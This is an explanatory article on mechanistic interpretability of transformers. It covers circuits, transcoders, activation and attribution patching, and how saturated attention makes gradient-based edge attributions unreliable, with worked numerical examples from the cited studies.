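# Local gradient attributions and global measures of interaction strength in transformer circuits

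## What a circuit is and what its edges measure

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer how a trained network does this. Much of the work in this field is finding circuits, which are small sets of internal parts, and the connections between them, that account for a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced a much-studied example, the circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

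Drawing a circuit means putting numbers on connections to show how strongly one part of the transformer influences another. That strength is less clearly defined than it sounds.

### The parts of a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, and the layers then add further vectors to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total at each position the residual stream. Every part of the model takes its input from this stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so the input to any later part is a plain sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier parts, and a researcher can ask what each term of that sum contributes. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before each part. Circuit analyses often hold its scale constant.)

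Attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query from the stream vector $x_i$, and a key and a value from the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The attention score of a query-key pair is a scaled dot product, where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

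The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one for each query:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head averages the values with these weights and maps the result back into the stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

In terms of the residual stream, the score is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j / \sqrt{d_h}$. The four matrices therefore affect the head's output only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from there and in what form. With the attention weights held fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors it copies from. The difficulty is the softmax, which makes each key's weight depend on every other key's score.

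MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work within one position. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, with bias terms left out,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries of $g(W_{\text{in}} x)$ are the neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the stream and adds one fixed vector in proportion to its activation. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the unnormalised scores of the possible next tokens.

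### Features

Many neurons activate on several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units for a fine-grained circuit. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to find better units, called features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a describable meaning.

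There are two common tools for the job, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the transcoder this form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector $z$ has far more entries than $x$, and each entry is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines what the feature responds to, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it adds to the output. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}$ plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ that keeps most features at zero. A transcoder learns to reproduce $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, the MLP layer's output for the same input $x$. A sparse autoencoder differs only in that it learns to reproduce $x$ itself.

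To learn what a feature represents, researchers look up the inputs that activate it most, or intervene along its decoder direction and watch what changes. Dunefsky and colleagues also multiplied one GPT-2 small feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind rating of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, they judged similar numbers interpretable, 41 and 38 respectively.

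Transcoders are useful for circuit work because their features connect to one another without passing through neurons. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between an autoencoder feature before an MLP layer and one after it, whereas a transcoder replaces the whole layer. The drawback is that the circuit then runs partly through a substitute. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can add to the output of every later MLP layer as well as their own. When they replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The gap is large, even though the test set excluded easy cases where the model was more than 80% confident. For work on a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs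 match exactly.

### Circuits and edges

A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its parts. These can be whole heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or features, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. An edge runs from a source to a target when the source's output is a direct input to the target's computation. Because the residual stream carries every output forward, almost every part has an edge to every later part, and the full graph is too dense to be useful as an explanation. A circuit is a sparse subgraph of this graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally as a subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task.

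Deciding which edges to keep requires an attribution for each, a number that measures how much the source contributed to the target or to the output. Methods differ in what they measure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that replaces the activation on one connection at a time, measures the effect on the output and deletes the connection if the effect falls below a threshold. In the feature graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, an edge's attribution is the source feature's linear contribution to the target feature on one prompt, with all attention weights frozen at their values on that prompt. These graphs include the OV side of each head, which moves information from one token to another, but omit the QK side, so they don't explain why the head attended to a particular token.

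Scoring edges as well as nodes matters. Most studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of every selected node. Makou and colleagues compared this with a stricter test that kept only the edges the algorithm had selected, and found that the looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

There is usually no single right circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency bands in the training data, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure from band to band. Yet edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, varied the sentence template instead, extracting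 a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits. That conclusion needs some caution because overlap between edge sets was misleading in the copying task, though a new template changes the input more than a rarer token does.

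### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard way to measure what a part does. The researcher replaces the part's activation with the value it takes on another prompt, reruns everything downstream, and sees how far the output moves. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer: "Paris") as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" (answer: "Rome") as the other one, here the reference prompt. A metric $\mathcal{L}$ reduces the output to one number, often the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a node $n$ as

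$$I(n;\, x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{ref}}) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{ref}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $n(x_{\text{ref}})$ is the node's activation on the reference prompt, and "do" marks a value the experimenter sets. A strongly negative $I$ means the model's preference for "Paris" depended on the node's original activation. The same experiment works on a single edge. Because a target's input is a sum, the experimenter can replace one source's term in that sum and leave every other target's input alone.

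Patching is the standard for measuring causal effect because it directly measures the change that the replacement produces, without approximating the model. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge faster methods by how well they recover the ranking that patching gives.

Activation patching needs a reference prompt because an activation has no natural "off" value. An activation can be set to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value and may push the rest of the network into states that never occur on real text. The choice of reference also determines what the experiment detects. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent its language, while using activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark.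 Neither experiment would detect a part that behaves identically on both of its prompts, however essential that part is. Zhang and Nanda tested the choice of reference on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around MLP layer 16 when they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, but it hardly stood out when they swapped in another subject. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model outside its normal range, and recommend swapping the subject instead.

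The measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. The formula above describes noising, which puts a reference activation into the clean run. Denoising puts a clean activation into the reference run. If an output requires both A and B, noising A breaks it, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still wrong. If either A or B would suffice, noising A alone has no effect, but denoising A alone restores the output. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When one of the heads that copy the name in the "Mary" sentence is disabled, a backup head takes over part of its work. A part can therefore have a small patching effect even if it contributes a lot in the unpatched model.

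Patching takes one forward pass (one full run of the model) for each node, on each pair of prompts. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and edges far outnumber nodes. Estimating all the effects at once from a gradient is appealing because it takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Three meanings of influence, and a head with two keys

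"How strongly does A affect B?" can mean three things. The first is sensitivity, or how fast B changes when A's activation changes by a tiny amount on a given prompt. The second is the effect of replacement, or how far B moves on that prompt when A takes a particular other value, which patching measures. Both are local attributions, since they come from the model's behaviour at or near one input. The third is how strongly A affects B over every input the model might receive, which requires a global measure.

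A patching experiment on one prompt can't establish how two features interact across all prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a Polish-surname feature causes a later feature to activate. English surnames might also activate the later feature on prompts that the experiment did not include, and on other prompts the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later feature is inactive.

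All three questions have exact answers in a very small attention head. Give it one query and two keys, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and call the gap between them $d = s_1 - s_2$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_1}$ gives the weight on key 1:

$$a_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

This is the logistic function of $d$, and key 2 receives the remainder, $1 - \sigma(d)$. In a head with many keys, if only $s_1$ varies, the weight on key 1 is still $\sigma(d)$, now with $d = s_1 - \log \sum_{m \ge 2} e^{s_m}$. Kramár and colleagues make the same observation about changing a single key.

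For something concrete, let key 1 sit on "Mary" and key 2 on "John", and let the metric be the head's contribution to the logit of "Mary". If copying from a position adds $u_1$ or $u_2$ to that logit, the metric is

$$y = \sigma(d)\, u_1 + (1 - \sigma(d))\, u_2$$

With $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$, $y$ is the attention weight on "Mary". Suppose $d = 1$ on the clean prompt, so $y = 0.731$. Raising $d$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by about 0.002, a sensitivity of roughly 0.197 per unit of score. If replacing key 1 with the corresponding key from a reference prompt lowers $s_1$ by 2, then $d$ becomes $-1$, $y$ drops to 0.269, and the replacement effect is $-0.462$.

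Answering the global question requires choosing a set of inputs and a way to combine the results. If the data also contain the same pair of prompts in the opposite order, with the metric unchanged, the gap for that order goes from $-1$ to 1 and the effect is $+0.462$. The average effect over both orders is then zero, even though the key moves the output by nearly half its range each time. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.462. Kramár and colleagues define a node's contribution as the absolute value of the average effect, but their gradient-based estimate averages the absolute values so that positive and negative effects do not cancel.

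## How a gradient becomes an attribution, and why it depends on the input

Attribution patching replaces the many reruns of activation patching with a single linear approximation. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*. Kramár and colleagues date it to 2022 and credit Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) with suggesting the same approximation earlier.

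### The first-order formula

Hold the clean prompt fixed and let only the activation of one node $n$ vary. The metric is then a function of that activation alone:

$$f(v) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow v))\big)$$

Activation patching measures $f(n(x_{\text{ref}})) - f(n(x_{\text{clean}}))$. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces $f$ with its tangent at the clean activation:

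$$f(v) \approx f(n(x_{\text{clean}})) + \big(v - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \nabla f(n(x_{\text{clean}}))$$

Setting $v = n(x_{\text{ref}})$ and subtracting the unpatched value gives the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{ref}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimate is the difference in activation times the gradient at the clean prompt. In the head with two keys, where the slope was 0.197 and the replacement lowered the score by 2, this gives $-2 \times 0.197 = -0.393$. The true effect was $-0.462$, so the tangent underestimates its size by about 15%.

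The saving comes from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the metric to compute its derivative with respect to every activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. After that, each node needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. Patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 separate patches, and Nanda estimated the speedup for this case at about 30,000 times.

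The formula also works in the other direction. Nanda took the gradient on the reference prompt and estimated the effect of patching clean activations into it, whereas Kramár and colleagues took the gradient on the clean prompt. The two choices can give very different estimates. Suppose the reference prompt in the two-key example had a gap of $-3$ instead of $-1$. The weight on "Mary" would change by 0.68 between the two prompts, but the tangent at the clean end gives an estimate of 0.79 and the tangent at the reference end gives 0.18, because the curve is much flatter there.

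Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing the "John and Mary" sentence. They agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream at a position and for the first MLP layer. He explains that a tangent approximates small changes well, and these changes are large. Layer normalisation adds to the error because it rescales the stream to a fixed length, so a small step along the stream's own direction changes nothing after the rescaling. The gradient estimate for the part of a patch in that direction is therefore zero, even when the patch replaces most of the stream.

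### From nodes to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to every edge of the graph and called the result edge attribution patching. For an edge from source $u$ to target $t$, the score is

$$\hat{I}(u \to t) = \big(u(x_{\text{ref}}) - u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_t}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

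where $\mathrm{in}_t$ is the input to the target. The gradient covers only what reaches the metric through $t$, so the score leaves out the source's effect by other routes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still defines the method this way.

A target's input is a sum over sources, so the same gradient applies to every edge into that target, and one matrix multiplication gives the scores for all source-target pairs. Nanda, who had already sketched this version, points out that the scores of all edges into a target add up to the target's own attribution. This holds if the normalisation scale stays constant.

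Syed and colleagues find a circuit by averaging each edge's absolute score over many prompt pairs and keeping the $k$ edges with the highest averages. They tested the ranking on three tasks for which earlier researchers had published a circuit, measuring how well it separated the published edges from the rest. It beat ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, on two of the three tasks.

This result is strange because ACDC measures the quantity that the gradient only estimates. Syed and colleagues checked whether the estimates were very accurate and found that they were not. On a task of completing Python docstrings, the scores correlated weakly with real patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. For the worst outliers, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The effect grew fastest at the start and then levelled off, so the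 gradient at the clean value overestimated the total effect. The success on circuits is evidence that the important edges tend to rank near the top, but it is little evidence that the size of any one score is right. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the published circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison, because people found them by hand.

The formula can also fail completely with some metrics. ACDC's inventors recommended the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the original. With no patch, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using metrics such as the difference between two logits.

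### Two ways in which the input matters

A local gradient attribution multiplies an activation, or a difference between two activations, by a gradient. Either factor can change from prompt to prompt, and the consequences are very different depending on which one changes.

If the slope is constant and only the source's activation varies, a surname feature with activation 4 on one prompt and 1 on another contributes four times as much on the first. Dividing the contribution by the activation gives the same number both times, so that number describes the connection on every prompt even though the contribution depends on the input.

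The slope can also vary with the input. The simplest case is a product, $y = ab$, whose slope in $a$ is $b$. If $b$ is 5 on one prompt and 0 on the next, raising $a$ by 1 raises $y$ by 5 on the first prompt and has no effect on the second. Both slope measurements are correct, but you can't predict one from the other. Attention scores have this form because a score is the dot product of a query and a key, so its slope with respect to the key is the query.

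Attention heads also multiply each value by an attention weight. In the two-key head, $u_1$ is the amount that copying from "Mary" adds to the logit, and the slope of $y$ in $u_1$ is the attention weight $a_1$. Suppose $a_1$ is 0.9 on one prompt, where the gap between the scores is about 2.2, and 0.02 on another, where the gap is about $-3.9$. One extra unit of $u_1$ then adds 45 times as much to the logit on the first prompt as on the second, even though the OV circuit and the source are the same and only the gap between the scores differs.

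Dunefsky and colleagues used this distinction to argue for transcoders. When the path from one autoencoder feature to a later one runs through an MLP layer, both the source's activation and the slope depend on the input. Between two transcoder features at the same position, the direct contribution is

$$z_s\, (D_s \cdot E_t)$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation, $D_s$ its decoder vector and $E_t$ the target's encoder vector. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so only the activation varies. If the source sits at another position $j$ and one attention head carries its output to the target's position $i$, the contribution becomes

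$$a_{ij}\, z_s\, (E_t \cdot W_O W_V D_s)$$

The bracket is again fixed, but the attention weight $a_{ij}$, which varies with the input, now multiplies it. Transcoders therefore remove the varying slope of the MLP layers but not that of attention.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published attribution graphs that hold the remaining slopes fixed. For a single prompt, they replace the MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, add error terms to correct the transcoders, and freeze the attention patterns (the attention weights of every head) and the normalisation denominators.

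After these changes the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. The input to that threshold, the pre-activation $h_t$, is a plain sum over earlier nodes. With bias terms left out,

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge in the graph, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all routes from source to target through residual connections and attention heads. The contribution of a route through several heads is multiplied by the attention weight and OV circuit of each. To compute the edges into a target, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass from that target and block the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.

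An edge is thus still an activation times a gradient. It equals the negative of the attribution patching estimate for the direct effect on $h_t$ of setting the source to zero. Because the function is now linear, this estimate is exact within the rewritten model.

Because of freezing, the edges into a feature account exactly for its whole pre-activation, with nothing left over for interactions between sources, and a researcher can follow them backwards from the output. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output through features that promote the matching letter in the right place. When the researchers suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial weakened too.

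The word "National" appears to matter little in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the QK side, which these graphs omit. They accept this omission as part of a two-step approach that goes back to Elhage and colleagues, which first explains the behaviour given the attention pattern and then explains the pattern. The second step needs other tools, such as the QK attributions that Ameisen's team added later.

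Freezing makes the edges linear, but their weights still depend on the prompt because the frozen attention weights are factors in $w_{s \to t}$. An edge through the head whose attention weight fell from 0.9 to 0.02 would be 45 times weaker, per unit of activation, on the second prompt. Only the part of an edge that runs directly along the residual stream has the same strength on every prompt, and this strength is called its virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues compare the rewritten model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They say that the field's goal is a graph whose edges are valid globally, and that their own is valid only locally.

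Even on its own prompt, the graph describes the rewritten model, and the original may respond differently to a change. Over 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn from the original model and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. This is decent evidence that the graphs are a useful guide to which features affect which, but the perturbation experiments kept attention patterns fixed, so they did not test what happens when those patterns can change. In a separate test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to both models. One layer later, the resulting changes had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but over further layers they differed more, especially in size. The researchers suspect this is partly due to the missing normalisation denominators.

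### The residual-stream graphs of July 2025

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wanted to know which attention heads carried each edge. This is hard with cross-layer transcoders because information can pass between two features through one head or a series of heads in different layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, so each head's share is easy to compute.

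They also considered two designs that would have kept the transcoders or something like them: training autoencoders on each attention layer's output, or training a transcoder-like replacement for attention. Both accumulated larger reconstruction errors across layers, until error terms dominated the attributions.

The price of their choice is that the original MLP layers are back. An edge between adjacent layers now has a part that runs through attention, a part that runs along the residual stream and a part that runs through the MLP's neurons. Leaving normalisation aside, the slope of the MLP part is

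$$D_t^{\top}\, W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{diag}\big(g'(W_{\text{in}}\, x)\big)\, W_{\text{in}}\, D_s$$

where $D_s$ and $D_t$ are the decoder vectors of the two features and $g'$ is the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity. That slope depends on $x$, the entire stream at that position, and therefore on every other active feature.

A single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ from two features shows why the attribution depends on the input. When $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 2$, the neuron is active and its slope in $z_1$ is 1. If $z_2$ is 0 instead, the neuron is off and the slope is 0. Feature 1 therefore has an edge to the neuron on the first prompt but not on the second, although it is equally active on both. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and a new prompt changes many of their slopes.

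Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through the MLP layers may be uninterpretable, or highly "local" to the prompt. They present this as a risk they accepted in exchange for smaller errors, not as something they measured. But the formula makes the concern serious. To work out how each edge's strength changes on a new prompt, a reader of the March graphs needs the attention weights and normalisation factors, while a reader of the July graphs also needs the slope of every neuron along the way.

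### What a local attribution can answer

None of this counts against local attributions when the question is itself local. Somebody who wants to know why a model wrote "DAG" on one prompt doesn't need the edges to hold on any other. What matters then is how far the tangent departs from the true function between the two activations being compared. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

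$$I - \hat{I} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the starting activation. The constant $L_3$ limits how quickly $H$ can change as the activation changes. If the metric is linear in the activation, $H$ and $L_3$ are both zero and the attribution is exact. For a smooth metric, the error is small when the change is small. In the two-key head, the error is 15% of the true effect when the score is lowered by 2, and about 4% when it is lowered by 0.2.

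The smoothness has to hold all the way to the output. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network along a patch was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own nonlinearity. The two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$), so a researcher can't tell whether an attribution is reliable by looking only at its component.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching, which takes little compute, to rank every component, and then checking the top candidates with real patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) starts from the same estimate and uses exact measurements where it looks unreliable. When only the top candidates are checked, a score that is wrongly near zero does more harm than an inflated one, because real patching would correct the inflated score but nobody will look at the low-scoring component again.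 Nanda expected attribution patching to do well when a patch moves an attention weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and badly when a crucial weight starts out very close to 0 or 1.

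## What saturated attention does to the gradient

Attribution patching fails when a crucial attention weight is near 0 or 1, because the derivative of the softmax shrinks towards zero as a head's attention concentrates on one key. The gradient through the softmax is then close to zero, even if the output depends entirely on which key the head attends to.

### The slope of the softmax

Take one query and drop its index, so that $s_j$ is the score of key $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight, and write $Z = \sum_m e^{s_m}$ for the denominator. Raising $s_j$ increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction $a_j = e^{s_j}/Z$. By the quotient rule,

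$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j} Z - e^{s_j} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = a_j(1 - a_j)$$

For any other key $k$, only the denominator changes:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_k} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -a_k a_j$$

In the head with two keys, the weight on "Mary" is $p = \sigma(d)$ and its slope in the gap $d$ is $p(1-p)$.

| Score gap $d$ | Weight on "Mary" | Slope $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
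| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.00034 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |

As the gap grows from 5 to 10, the weight rises by less than one percentage point, while the slope falls by a factor of almost 150. Beyond a gap of about 4, the slope is roughly $e^{-d}$, so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit the gap grows. Negative gaps of the same size give the same slopes, with the weight near 0 instead of 1.

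By the chain rule, this small number multiplies the gradient of everything that acts through the score. For the key on "Mary",

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial k_1} = p(1-p)\,(u_1 - u_2)\,\frac{q}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

and any earlier feature that helped to form that key inherits the factor $p(1-p)$ along this route. The same holds for features that helped to form the query. The route through the value is unaffected, because the slope of $y$ in $u_1$ is $p$ itself, which is 0.9997 at a gap of 8. A gradient attribution on a saturated head therefore gives nearly full weight to whatever supplied the copied information, and almost none to whatever made the head attend there.

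### Errors in both directions

Suppose the gap is 8 on the clean prompt, and patching in a key from the reference prompt moves it to $-2$. The weight on "Mary" falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient estimate of the drop is $10 \times 0.00034$, or about 0.003, which is more than 250 times too small. A ranking of components by estimated effect would therefore place this key among those with no effect.

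Taking the gradient at the other end helps in this case. The slope at a gap of $-2$ is 0.105, which gives an estimate of 1.05. This is too large but of the right order of magnitude. It would not help if the reference prompt had a gap of $-8$. The head would then switch completely from one name to the other, but the gradient at either end would predict a change of only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues warn that a linear estimate of attention is especially poor when one or both endpoints are saturated.

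The error has the opposite sign when the patch starts where the softmax is steep and ends where it is flat. Increasing the gap from 0 to 8 raises the weight by 0.50, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 2.0. That would bring the weight to 2.5, above the maximum possible value of 1.

Real heads choose among many keys, and a given score lead saturates attention less when there are more keys. A lemma in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) implies that if one key's score exceeds every other score by at least $\Delta$, the other $K - 1$ keys together hold at most $(K-1)e^{-\Delta}$ of the attention. With two keys and a lead of 8, this bound is about 0.0003. If there are 1,000 keys and the other 999 all trail by exactly 8, the leading key holds only about 0.75 of the attention, and its slope is still 0.19. A head that saturates on a short prompt may thus respond to small changes on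 a long one with the same lead.

### When attended keys carry similar values

The gradient can also vanish when no single weight is near 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, traced this to keys whose values do the same job, and named the effect attention self-repair. Let $g_k = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial a_k$ be the rate at which the metric changes with the weight on key $k$. In the two-key head, $g_k$ is just $u_k$. A change in one score alters every weight, so the chain rule has a term for each:

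$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = g_j\, a_j (1 - a_j) - \sum_{k \ne j} g_k\, a_k a_j = a_j \sum_{k \ne j} a_k\, (g_j - g_k)$$

The last step uses $1 - a_j$ being the sum of the other weights. The sum on the right equals $g_j$ minus the attention-weighted average of all the $g_k$. To first order, raising a score changes the metric only if copying more from that key would move the metric differently from what the head already copies. If one key has nearly all the weight, the average is close to that key's own $g$, so the difference is nearly zero. The difference is also zero for each of five keys that share all the weight and have the same $g$.

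Edin and colleagues turned this into a bound, their Proposition 3.1. Choose a small threshold $\epsilon$ and let $\mathcal{I}_\epsilon$ be the set of keys with weight above it. If $g$ is equal for all keys in the set, then for every key $j$ in it,

$$\left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} \right| \le \epsilon\, a_j \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{I}_\epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

In the proof, terms that compare two keys inside the set are zero by assumption, and each remaining term has a weight of at most $\epsilon$. The bound can be loose on long prompts because it grows with the number of keys outside the set. A thousand keys of weight 0.0005 are each negligible by a threshold of 0.01, but together they hold half the attention. The gradient is sure to be small only if the attended keys jointly hold nearly all the attention, or if the remaining keys have similar effects too.

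Their example has weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and values $(1, 1, 0)$. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but scores of 10, 10 and 0 produce almost the same weights. With these scores, the output is 0.99998 and the gradient for the first score is about 0.00001. Lowering the first score by 20 barely changes the output, because its weight moves to the second key, which has the same value. Lowering the first two scores by 20 moves almost all the weight to the third key, and the output falls to 0.0001. As with the backup heads in the "Mary" circuit, removing one of two redundant parts reveals little about their combined effect.

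In the patch from 8 to $-2$, activation patching showed a large effect that the gradient missed. Here, patching one score gives the same result as the gradient, so the gradient is correct by the usual standard. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether anything is wrong depends on the question. The joint effect is the right quantity if the change under study would move several interacting scores, and otherwise the individual effect is.

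Replacing the query is a common change that can lower both leading scores at once, because all keys are compared with the same query. If it lowers each score by 20, the output drops by 1.0, whereas the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.0005. Patching and the gradient disagree here because the two leading keys act as a single key with a gap of 10.7, and that combined key is saturated even though neither weight exceeds 0.5.

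### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested for such errors in Pythia-12B. In their clean prompt, the model was given the city Barcelona and had to name the country. The reference prompt used Beijing instead. They treated every query, key, value and head output at every position as a separate node, patched each one, and plotted its rank by true effect against its rank by attribution patching. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many nodes with large effects, especially queries and keys.

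They also recorded how far each query or key patch moved any attention weight. Many of the missed nodes had moved one a long way, as we would expect if saturation had made the slope too small to reflect a large change in attention. Their repair provides better evidence. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each patch and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. This step accounted for most of the improvement on this prompt pair, and because it corrects only the softmax, the softmax very probably caused those misses. Other misses occurred because a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, so a small error in either one ruins the estimate.

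The plots compare ranks for a single prompt pair, so they do not show the total effect of the misses. Kramár and colleagues ran the wider comparison on other prompts, including two unrelated snippets of text, and on Pythia models from 410 million parameters up. They caution that their results may not carry over to other model families.

### Counting self-repair

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by the product $g_j a_j$, and kept those where at least two keys for the same query had a weight above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the values of $g$ among those keys were nearly equal, with a standard deviation less than a tenth of their mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200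 depending on the model and dataset.

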